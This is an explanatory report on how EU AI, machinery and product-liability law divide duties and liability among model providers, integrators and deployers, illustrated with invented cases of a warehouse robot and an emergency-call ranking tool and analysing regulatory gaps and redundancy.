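# Overlapping AI rules and gaps in responsibility for harm from general-purpose models

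## Who is in the AI supply chain, and what counts as a gap between rules?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to planning a delivery round, and companies can build it into many different products. Companies frequently adapt such models to particular fields, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. When one of these products hurts someone, laws on AI, laws on the safety of particular kinds of product, and laws on compensation can all apply at once. The European Union now has all three. Lawmakers wrote them at different times and for different purposes, so they may all miss a particular harm, leaving nobody with a duty to prevent it or pay for it. The gap might result from the split between the laws, or lawmakers might have chosen to leave that harm out of one law, in which case merging the laws would not close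 the gap.

### Three parties and one accident

In an invented case, a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it over the internet. Its terms of service neither mention robots nor forbid them. A robot maker in the EU buys access and builds a warehouse robot, a wheeled base with an arm that takes goods from racks. The robot's own computer runs the motors and a laser scanner that stops the wheels when something blocks the way. The model plans the work. The robot sends it a description of the racks and a list of goods to fetch, then carries out the steps the model returns.

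A logistics firm buys twenty of these robots. Eight months later, the model company replaces the model with a newer version, as its contract with the robot maker allows. Three weeks after that, the new version returns a plan in which the arm pulls a crate from the bottom of a stack. The stack falls and breaks the leg of a logistics firm employee standing beside the rack. The motors and the scanner worked as the robot maker designed them, and nothing was in the way of the wheels.

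The company that trained the model is the *model provider*. The robot maker is the *integrator*, the company that builds a model into a product or system and sells it. The logistics firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. These terms vary between texts. The AI Act calls the integrator the "provider" of the system, and product law calls it the manufacturer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the integrator the "deployer" and the logistics firm the "user".

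Each party knows something the others do not. According to Reed and colleagues, the company that trains a model knows its limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use it. The integrator adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, and is often smaller and less technically capable than the company it buys from. The deployer understands its own warehouse best but may not know about weaknesses that engineers found further up the supply chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the other companies. A company may withhold it, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a company may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the combination of technologies and appear only once the system is in use. The falling crates could fit any of these. The model provider might have known that the new version reasoned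 worse about stacked objects and not disclosed it; it might never have tested for that; or the new version might have been fine in general and bad only with the way this robot described its racks.

Real chains are longer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also count data suppliers, computing suppliers, hosting services and "model adapters", who retrain a model for a particular field before an integrator uses it. They argue that the difficulty comes from the distance between the first company and the harm, not from the length of the chain, since product liability has long coped with many sellers. A firm that builds a system for one task usually works with its customer and can foresee roughly what might go wrong, but a model provider often cannot, and in most areas of law people are not liable for what they could not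 foresee. Wang and colleagues still do not conclude that model providers should escape responsibility, since there are few of them, they keep control over what they release, and everyone downstream depends on them.

### Rules before sale and rules after harm

Safety rules apply mainly before a company first supplies a product in the EU, a step EU law calls *placing on the market*. They require the company to assess the risks, design them out where it can, test the product and keep records. Public authorities enforce these rules and can fine a company or take a dangerous product off the market before anyone gets hurt.

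Liability rules apply after harm, and victims enforce them by bringing claims. The worker with the broken leg would have to show, roughly, that a defect or fault caused damage. If the claim succeeds, the worker gets the money, whereas a fine goes to the state. A robot's maker can owe compensation even if the robot passed every safety check, and a regulator can punish a company whose robots have hurt no one.

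The distinction is not absolute. Some safety duties continue after sale, such as recalling a product that turns out to be dangerous, and the prospect of a lawsuit affects design decisions long before anyone is harmed. The choice between the two also depends on the harm. Money can partly compensate someone for a broken leg, but Wang and colleagues observe that remedies after the event may be inadequate where damage could be catastrophic or irreversible, which is an argument for stepping in earlier.

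Three EU laws matter most for the warehouse. Two are safety rules. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets the safety requirements that machines, including robots, must meet before sale. The third is a liability rule, the Product Liability Directive, which the EU rewrote in 2024. It makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, who don't have to prove carelessness.

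### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The most careful vocabulary for crowded legal territory comes from the US Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a manual for people who review government programmes, separates three conditions:

- *Fragmentation*: more than one agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there are opportunities to improve the service.
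- *Overlap*: several agencies or programmes have similar goals, carry out similar activities to reach them, or aim at similar beneficiaries.
- *Duplication*: two or more agencies or programmes do the same thing, or provide the same service to the same people.

GAO places fragmentation, overlap and duplication on a continuum because the first two can be early signs of the third. GAO looks for waste, and it estimated that action on its suggestions brought roughly $20 billion in financial benefits from 2011 to 2014. But it accepts that having several agencies in one field can be beneficial when the job is large or complex.

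These definitions are about agencies and spending programmes, so they need some adjustment to fit the laws that apply to the warehouse robot. GAO's definition of fragmentation also applies only where the service could be better. Without that condition, fragmentation means that more than one law or authority covers the same activity, so the law on the robot is fragmented because three laws apply to it. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap to the extent that both aim to make products safe before they are sold. They would duplicate each other if they made the integrator write the same risk assessment twice. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, has recommended reforms based on a study that prefers the looser phrase "shared regulatory space", because "redundancy" might suggest literal duplication.

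All of these terms describe too much law or too many officials. When there is too little of either, it helps to distinguish four kinds of gap. The examples below are hypothetical ways laws might go wrong, not statements of what EU law provides.

| Gap | What it is | How it might look in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | A harm or activity that no regime's definitions reach | AI law covers only a list of sensitive uses, machinery law covers only physical parts, and planning software reached over the internet is neither |
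| Hand-over gap | A duty that one regime leaves to another regime or party that does not take it up | AI law exempts robots because machinery law will deal with them, and machinery law contains no rule on planners |
| Information gap | A party has the duty to prevent harm but lacks the knowledge or access to do so | The integrator must assess the planner's risks but cannot examine the model and does not learn of the new version |
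| Compensation gap | Someone broke a rule, or a harm occurred, but the victim has no workable claim | A regulator fines the integrator, while the worker cannot prove which company's software caused the bad plan |

One accident can involve several of these gaps, and paying for the harm does not close all of them. Wang and colleagues write that oversight can work "as long as someone is liable in the end". That is a fair test of whether the worker's hospital bill will be paid, but a weaker test of prevention. An insurer might pay every claim promptly even though no company has the duty, or the information, to check how the new version of the model handles stacked crates.

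### Does overlap catch failures or cause them?

Two older theories of government give opposite answers about what happens when several authorities share a field. The political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with an emergency landing. His plane had a problem with its rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Redundancy makes airliners reliable, but Landau thought public administration treated every duplicated function as waste. He borrowed a result from the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes him: "it requires only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

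Suppose an authority that examines the robot misses a dangerous planner one time in ten. If a second authority misses just as often, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both miss the danger one time in a hundred. Three such authorities all miss it one time in a thousand. In general, if each authority misses with probability *p*, then *n* independent authorities all miss with probability *pⁿ*. Landau also argued that an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

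This assumes that the authorities check the same thing. If one authority examines only the software and another only the arm, both have to get it right, so each added authority makes failure more likely instead of less. In Acquisition Talk's extreme example, a process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable and without a backup, succeeds only 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Fragmentation can therefore mean either overlapping duties, which add backups, or duties divided without overlap, which add places to fail.

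Some evidence supports Landau outside engineering, but it is thin. *Redundancy in Public Transit* compared transport in three American urban areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where separate agencies ran buses and rapid rail, the combined system was more reliable than either agency because bus strikes and train breakdowns did not spread to the other service. But the single agency in Washington, D.C. also did better than the researchers expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. According to a Dutch university's record of *Redundant Accountability* (2010), a study of autonomous public agencies, having several bodies hold an agency to account makes it more likely that one of them will discover unwanted behaviour, but also raises the cost.

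The Bay Area result depended on the two agencies being almost completely independent, and that condition is the weak point of the whole argument. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, restates the engineering rule with the condition that backups must have independent risks of failure. The DC-10 airliner had backup hydraulic lines that ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part disabled all of them. Authorities can fail together in the same way. Suppose that in 5% of cases every authority relies on the same mistaken test report from the integrator, and that in the other cases each independently misses one dangerous planner in ten. One authority then misses 14.5% of dangerous planners, two miss about 6% and three about 5.1%. Adding more authorities cannot bring the figure below 5%. This seems a serious worry in an AI supply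 chain, since everyone who wants to know about the model may have to rely on the same model provider for information. The overlap also may not have been designed to be useful. Doran attributes overlapping programmes in the United States to the committee system in Congress, "by accident rather than by design".

The legal scholar William Buzbee challenges a different assumption, that officials try just as hard when they share responsibility for a problem. His *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) takes its name from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding another animal while all bear the cost. Regulators share an opportunity to regulate, and Buzbee argues that they tend to leave it unused because they have little political incentive to take on a problem that spans several jurisdictions. An official who does so will have trouble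 claiming credit and cannot control the other regulators, whose actions may make the new rule ineffective, while an official who does nothing is unlikely to be blamed. The status quo therefore persists, even where someone has the power to change it.

Buzbee makes the argument without numbers, but a hypothetical example illustrates it. Suppose that dealing with dangerous planners takes 4 units of an authority's money and effort, and that success is worth 10 in credit and avoided blame. An authority with sole charge acts. If two authorities share the field and split the 10, each can still expect 5, so acting remains worthwhile. If three share it, each can expect only 3.3, so none acts, even though the problem is just as worth solving. In practice, shared jurisdiction does not always lead to inaction. *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem (2021)* describes how mismatched and overlapping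 jurisdictions reduce the opportunities to deal with social ills at federal, state and local level, but in its case study three Hawai‘i counties did adopt their own ordinances.

How far the two theories conflict depends on how much an authority's effort drops when another joins it. If a second authority joins the one that misses one danger in ten alone, and both relax a little so that each misses two in ten, together they miss 4% and Landau is still right. If each relaxes so far that it misses four in ten, together they miss 16%, and one authority would have been better. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 32% for each authority. Neither theory establishes which side of that point real regulators fall on.

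Buzbee's argument is also weaker for liability than for safety rules. An injured worker wants compensation whether or not three authorities regulate the same field, and does not have to share credit with anyone. A lawsuit may therefore work as the kind of backup Landau had in mind, since it is prompted by an injury rather than an official's decision to investigate.

### The single-law test

A gap where several laws meet may not be caused by the number of laws. If the gap would remain under a single law that covered and excluded the same things, fragmentation did not cause it.

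The test is whether the gap would remain if lawmakers moved every relevant provision into one statute and kept the same decisions about which products, companies and kinds of damage it covers. If no law reaches planning software because lawmakers decided to exclude software supplied over the internet, a single statute with the same exclusion would leave the worker in the same position as the three laws did, so the exclusion causes the gap. If instead AI law exempts robots on the understanding that machinery law will cover planners, and machinery law never does, fragmentation causes the gap. Lawmakers did not decide to leave planners uncovered, and in a single statute the duty would have stayed in place because there would have been no second law to rely on.

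Information gaps need more care because "fragmentation" can mean a split between laws or a split between companies. Reed and colleagues use "accountability fragmentation" in the second sense, to mean that several companies in an AI supply chain each contribute to a result and none controls the whole. If lawmakers merged three laws into one, the model provider and the robot maker would still be separate companies, and the integrator would still be unable to see inside the model unless the new law required the provider to tell it more. That requirement would be a new choice, and lawmakers could equally well add it to one of the existing laws.

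The test depends on a judgement about what counts as the same choice, and people drafting one law for the whole field might choose differently from people drafting three. It also applies only to what the rules cover, not to what officials do. For a gap of Buzbee's kind, where the power exists and nobody uses it, we also need to ask whether one authority with the same powers would have acted, and it is not obvious that it would. Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that consolidating agencies will not solve the problems that overlapping powers create, and they favour joint rule-making and formal agreements between agencies instead. Biber (2012), replying to them, treats the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up as one that governments will always face. A merged authority still has departments, and GAO's definition of fragmentation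 already covers several organisations inside one agency.

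## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between model provider, integrator and deployer?

Under the AI Act, the model provider has duties relating to the general-purpose model, the integrator to the AI system that contains it, and the deployer to the use of that system. Most of the integrator's and deployer's duties apply only if the system is high-risk, meaning that it must meet the Act's most extensive safety requirements. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use its supplier specifies.

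An emergency-call tool illustrates these duties better than the warehouse robot, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed machinery from most of the Act. In this invented case, a software firm uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that reads transcripts of emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. An ambulance service uses the ranking to decide where to send crews first. One caller describes a stroke in an unusual way, the tool ranks the call as minor, and the ambulance arrives too late.

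### The model provider

A model provider must write two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of that provision. One set, which authorities receive on request, covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The other must give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*.

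Annex XII to the Act lists the minimum content of the integrators' set:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the provider's acceptable-use policy
- release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means an integrator needs to build the model into a system
- the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it

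Test results and known failures are not on the list. They would be covered only by the general duty to explain the model's limitations, which still protects trade secrets. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, does not have to write either set of documents unless the model carries systemic risk.

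In the Act, systemic risk means a risk that comes from the most capable models and could do large-scale damage across the many products that use them. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this most capable class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft and attack. A provider can use a Code of Practice to show that it complies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code requires a provider to assign four jobs, from owning a risk to checking that colleagues have managed it, but all four are inside the model company.

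Integrators benefit from Article 55 only indirectly. A provider that looks for dangerous behaviour may fix what it finds, but Article 55 gives integrators no right to see the findings. The provider is also looking for large-scale dangers, so a model's tendency to misread unusual descriptions of a stroke would probably not qualify unless many health services used the same model in the same way.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

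*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats companies that retrain, or fine-tune, a model as a separate group alongside model providers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no such category, so a fine-tuner either becomes the provider of a new model or has no duties as a model provider.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without. A modifier who becomes a provider has to write Article 53 documents only about the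 changes.

Few firms that modify a model will reach the one-third threshold. Suppose the original model was trained on 15 trillion words and the software firm retrains it on 100 million words of call transcripts. Computing rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the retraining uses about 1/150,000 of the computing used for the original training. The firm would need to retrain on 5 trillion words to reach a third. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly treats modifiers who become providers as exceptions.

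The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a rough measure of danger, since a short round of retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. Adaptations below the threshold can also go undocumented. If a specialist company makes such an adaptation for medical language and sells the result to the software firm, the original provider has documented only the original model, and nobody has to produce Article 53 documents about the adaptation. The software firm has to obtain that information by contract.

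### The integrator and its intended purpose

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting, exam-scoring and credit-scoring as examples. Annex III also includes ranking emergency calls.

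A general-purpose model has no high-risk purpose until somebody gives it one, so the same model can be used in a call-ranking tool that is high-risk and an advertisement-writing tool that is not. The Act defines intended purpose by what the supplier writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, which gives suppliers a good deal of control over their own duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit that control. They make providers responsible for describing a clear and unambiguous purpose, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

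Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area can still avoid being classified as high-risk if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The software firm might argue that its tool only prepares a summary for a human dispatcher. It would have to document that assessment, and an authority could disagree and require the firm to correct it.

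The supplier's description matters less for safety components. Under the 2026 amendment, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, however its supplier describes it. Most entries in Annex III have no similar test based on the consequences of failure.

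A system's purpose is also hard to identify when nobody has decided on it. In one of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant, and some personnel staff start using it to compare job candidates. It's unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. A strict reading would make many ordinary users providers, while a lenient one would leave some automated hiring outside the rules. Schnurr considers agents a harder case because a system that plans and acts on its own may end up performing a high-risk task that no company chose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover linked and agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This is more helpful when someone set that purpose than when it emerged during use.

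Once a system is high-risk, its provider (here the software firm) must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, write instructions, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16, which makes the provider responsible for meeting these requirements. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets them, then monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

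### The deployer

The ambulance service's duties are lighter. Under *Article 26* of the EU AI Act, it must use the tool according to the instructions, monitor it, and appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell its staff before it introduces the tool. If it has reason to think following the instructions creates a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authority and stop using the tool. After a serious incident, it must tell the supplier immediately, then the authorities.

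Many of these duties rely on the integrator's instructions, so missing information about the model affects the deployer as well as the integrator. If the software firm never learned that the model misreads unusual descriptions, its instructions will not warn the dispatchers, and a service that follows them has still met the requirement in Article 26 on that point.

### How Article 25 moves duties along the chain

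These roles can change after a system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other company takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider:

1. **Rebranding.** The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The parties can allocate the duties differently by contract.
2. **Substantial modification.** The company substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
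3. **Change of purpose.** The company gives a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A separate rule makes a product manufacturer the provider of a high-risk safety component that reaches the market under the manufacturer's name.

A modification is substantial if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. Replacing the model inside a system can qualify. Schnurr describes a recruitment vendor that installs a newer version of the underlying model, which markedly affects accuracy, and concludes that whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated such updates. Vendors therefore have a reason to write that assessment broadly. The rule is less clear when the model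 provider replaces the model on its own servers. Article 25 applies to any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system, which, read literally, could include the model provider. No authority has had to decide whether it does, because Article 25 does not apply until December 2027.

Some dangerous changes involve no substantial modification. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the scoring system updates it within a plan that its assessment covered. The unchanged alarm system now receives scores with a slightly different meaning and may miss patients who are getting worse. Each supplier still has to monitor its own system, but the modification rule does not require anyone to reassess the two together.

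When a company becomes the new provider by one of the three routes, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and give it the information, technical access and help it needs. The 2026 amendment specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The known failure modes are probably the most valuable to the software firm, since they could include the error that delayed the ambulance.

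But this duty falls on a company that put an AI *system* on the market. If the software firm bought access to a bare model and built the first system around it, there is no original provider to disclose anything. The firm has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, access and assistance the supplier will give. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies this covers. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that officials in the European Parliament wanted to extend cooperation to model providers and to make breaches punishable. The final law does both, and breaches of Article 25(2) or 25(4) can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies.

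Companies that would need a supplier agreement often do not deal with each other directly. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that an integrator may buy a model through a cloud company, or build on an assistant that itself uses another company's model. The integrator and some of its suppliers may not know about each other. An agent that calls an outside search service while running also adds a new supplier. Schnurr recommends that each company make an agreement with its direct supplier and that information pass down the chain. That seems workable, though Article 25(4) does not clearly require a supplier's own suppliers to take part, and each extra link adds a point where a warning could get lost.

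Article 25(4) requires suppliers to make a written agreement with any integrator that puts their product in a high-risk system. Open-source suppliers are exempt if they publish tools, services, processes or components, but not if they publish a general-purpose model. Article 53, however, exempts many of the same models from documentation. The developer of an open model without systemic risk therefore need not write documents for integrators, but must make an agreement with every integrator that uses the model in a high-risk system, even those that downloaded it anonymously. An integrator that has the model's parameters can at least examine and test it more freely than one that uses a closed model over the internet.

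### When the supplier has ruled out high-risk use

The disclosure duty in Article 25(2) does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

Suppose the software firm built its tool on a finished chat assistant whose terms forbid high-risk uses. The firm takes on the full set of provider duties because it gave the assistant a new purpose. The assistant's maker does not have to give the firm documentation, a list of failure modes or access for testing. The exception does not require the maker to enforce its ban. Schnurr notes that it is unsettled what form a ban must take and whether technical safeguards must support it.

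There is a reasonable case for the exception. The maker may have a huge number of customers and little idea what they build, and the software firm ignored the terms when it could have chosen another supplier. Without the exception, any customer could impose new costs on the maker by misusing its product. The argument is weaker if most leading suppliers adopt the same clause, because integrators then have no real alternative. It is weaker still if the maker knows that customers ignore the clause and keeps selling to them.

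Article 25(4) contains no matching exception, so the maker might still have to sign a supplier agreement. Schnurr considers this unclear and proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) too, unless they have a contract concerning the high-risk system and their conduct shows that they knew of and accepted the use. The think tank CERRE published both of his papers in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft is a large supplier of AI to other businesses and would benefit from a wider exception, though the proposal does try to stop suppliers from avoiding the duty merely by adding a clause to their terms. Under the current law, an integrator whose supplier refuses to sign may itself be in breach, since Article 25(4) binds both sides.

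This is an information gap, and it passes the single-law test because the duty and its exception are in the same paragraph of the same law. Merging the AI Act with product law would not change the software firm's position.

### How far Article 53 fills the gap

Article 53 has no exception for a model provider that has ruled out high-risk use. It might therefore give an integrator information that Article 25(2) lets such a provider withhold. The table compares what an integrator needs for some of its main duties, based on Schnurr's suggestions, with what Article 53 and Annex XII provide.

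| Integrator's duty | What it needs from the supplier | What Article 53 and Annex XII provide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks already found, measures taken, scope of testing | Intended tasks and acceptable uses, plus a general account of limitations |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Type and quality of data, checks for bias | Type, origin and selection of data |
| Logs (Article 12) | Records of what the model did | Nothing specific |
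| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Performance in different settings, triggers of failure, weaknesses | A general account of capabilities and limitations |
| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Notice of changes, new risks, and incidents in other products | Updated documents, but no specific duty to pass on incident reports |

The match is best for data and worst for events after sale. The general duty could require more than the list, since the documents must also enable integrators to comply with the Act, and a regulator could decide that this requires disclosing known failure modes. Companies that signed the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice have also committed to answer integrators' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. But trade secrets remain protected, and the duty in Article 53 is to companies that intend to integrate the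 model itself. A firm that builds on a finished assistant may have no dealings with the model's provider, particularly if a different company made the assistant. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models.

Schnurr accepts that an integrator without the model provider's documents can, in principle, test the finished system on its own. The software firm could run ten thousand old calls through its tool and compare the rankings with what happened to the patients. It would probably find the common errors, but it could easily miss a rare one that the model provider already knows about from another customer. An integrator can also complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if a model provider breaks its duties.

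Most evidence on what companies disclose concerns disclosure to the public. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they built a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers used reports that companies submitted and gathered public information on those that did not take part. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and how people use their models and the effects of that use.

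The drop from 58 overstates the decline, because the researchers changed the indicators and the set of companies between editions. A low score doesn't prove a breach of Article 53, since a provider can give documents to integrators privately. The scores also predate the Commission's power to enforce the rules on models. Still, an integrator without a contract with the model provider depends on public information, which was scarce for most of these companies.

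### Who supervises whom

Only the Commission can enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems.

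| Who built the call-ranking tool | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the tool | Supervisor of the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent software firm | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| The model provider, or a company in its group | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |

The AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. National authorities still supervise some systems even where one group developed both the model and the system. These include systems related to products under EU safety laws, those in critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police, border agencies, banks and courts.

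Two identical call-ranking tools can thus have different supervisors, depending on who owns the companies that made them. Landau would have regretted the word "exclusive" because it removes the backup that a second authority might provide, while Buzbee might have welcomed it because an authority with sole charge cannot easily blame another for doing nothing. Under the amendment, a national authority with good reason to suspect a breach in a system under the AI Office can still ask the office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will act.

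It is less clear who handles disputes over supplier agreements. If a model provider refuses to sign one with the independent software firm, the dispute concerns a model provider, but Article 25 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, not the chapter on models. If the chapter determines who handles the case, it goes to a national authority, which may know little about the model. An authority that cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. But that information goes to the authority, not the software firm, and usually after something has gone wrong.

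### When the duties begin

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including Articles 25 and 26 |
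| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety laws |

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the meantime, the Commission can fine a model provider for poor documentation, but the software firm does not yet have the high-risk duties for which it would need the documents, or any right to disclosure under Article 25.

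Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a call-ranking tool for a public ambulance service, must still comply by 2 August 2030. A similar tool designed for private operators has no deadline unless its design changes significantly, and the amendment does not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change.

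## Who answers for AI built into machinery?

The manufacturer of a machine answers for the safety of the whole machine, including any AI it bought from another company. From 20 January 2027 this duty comes from the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The AI Act was going to add its own duties for high-risk AI. In July 2026 lawmakers removed most of those duties for machinery and told the European Commission to write equivalents into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The Commission does not have to copy the duties that require suppliers and deployers to help the manufacturer.

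### What the manufacturer must do

The warehouse robot is machinery because it is a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, built for a specific application. Before selling it, the robot maker must assess its risks and address them in a fixed order. The maker must first remove hazards through design where it can, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally warn users about any risks still left. It then compiles a technical file, carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the robot complies and attaches the CE mark. By drawing up the declaration, the maker takes responsibility for the robot's compliance.

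Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements. None mentions general-purpose models, but several apply to a robot that takes its plans from one:

- Errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations.
- A connection to a remote device must not lead to one either, and nor must the loss of a network connection.
- The manufacturer must take precautions against falling objects.
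- A control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

The risk assessment should also cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. The robot maker therefore had to consider whether the model might one day return a plan that pulls a crate from the bottom of a stack. It could have added a simple check that rejects such plans from any version of the model. Under the regulation, a manufacturer that cannot fully meet an objective because of the state of the art must come as close as possible. That might excuse a robot maker for not making a language model perfectly reliable, but it would hardly excuse leaving out the check.

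The duties after sale are lighter. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if the machine is dangerous. Manufacturers must test samples and keep a register of complaints only where the risks justify it.

The regulation places duties on manufacturers, their authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A model provider has none of these roles unless it supplies something that itself counts as a product under the regulation.

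### Software as a safety component

Under the European Union's machinery rules, software can be a safety component if it meets four conditions. Its supplier must intend it to perform a safety function, meaning a protective measure against a risk, and must sell it separately. Its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place.

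A firm that sells person-detection software for robots would meet these conditions and so become a manufacturer itself. The provider of the warehouse planner would not meet them, because the planner's purpose is to fetch goods and the robot cannot do its job without it.

Most manufacturers assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. When a system is built in, the outside body examines only that system. If a robot maker buys a person detector that has already passed, installing it does not by itself require a second outside assessment.

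Manufacturers in a further 19 categories, including certain saws and presses, may self-assess only if they follow official technical standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Ordinary industrial robots are on neither list.

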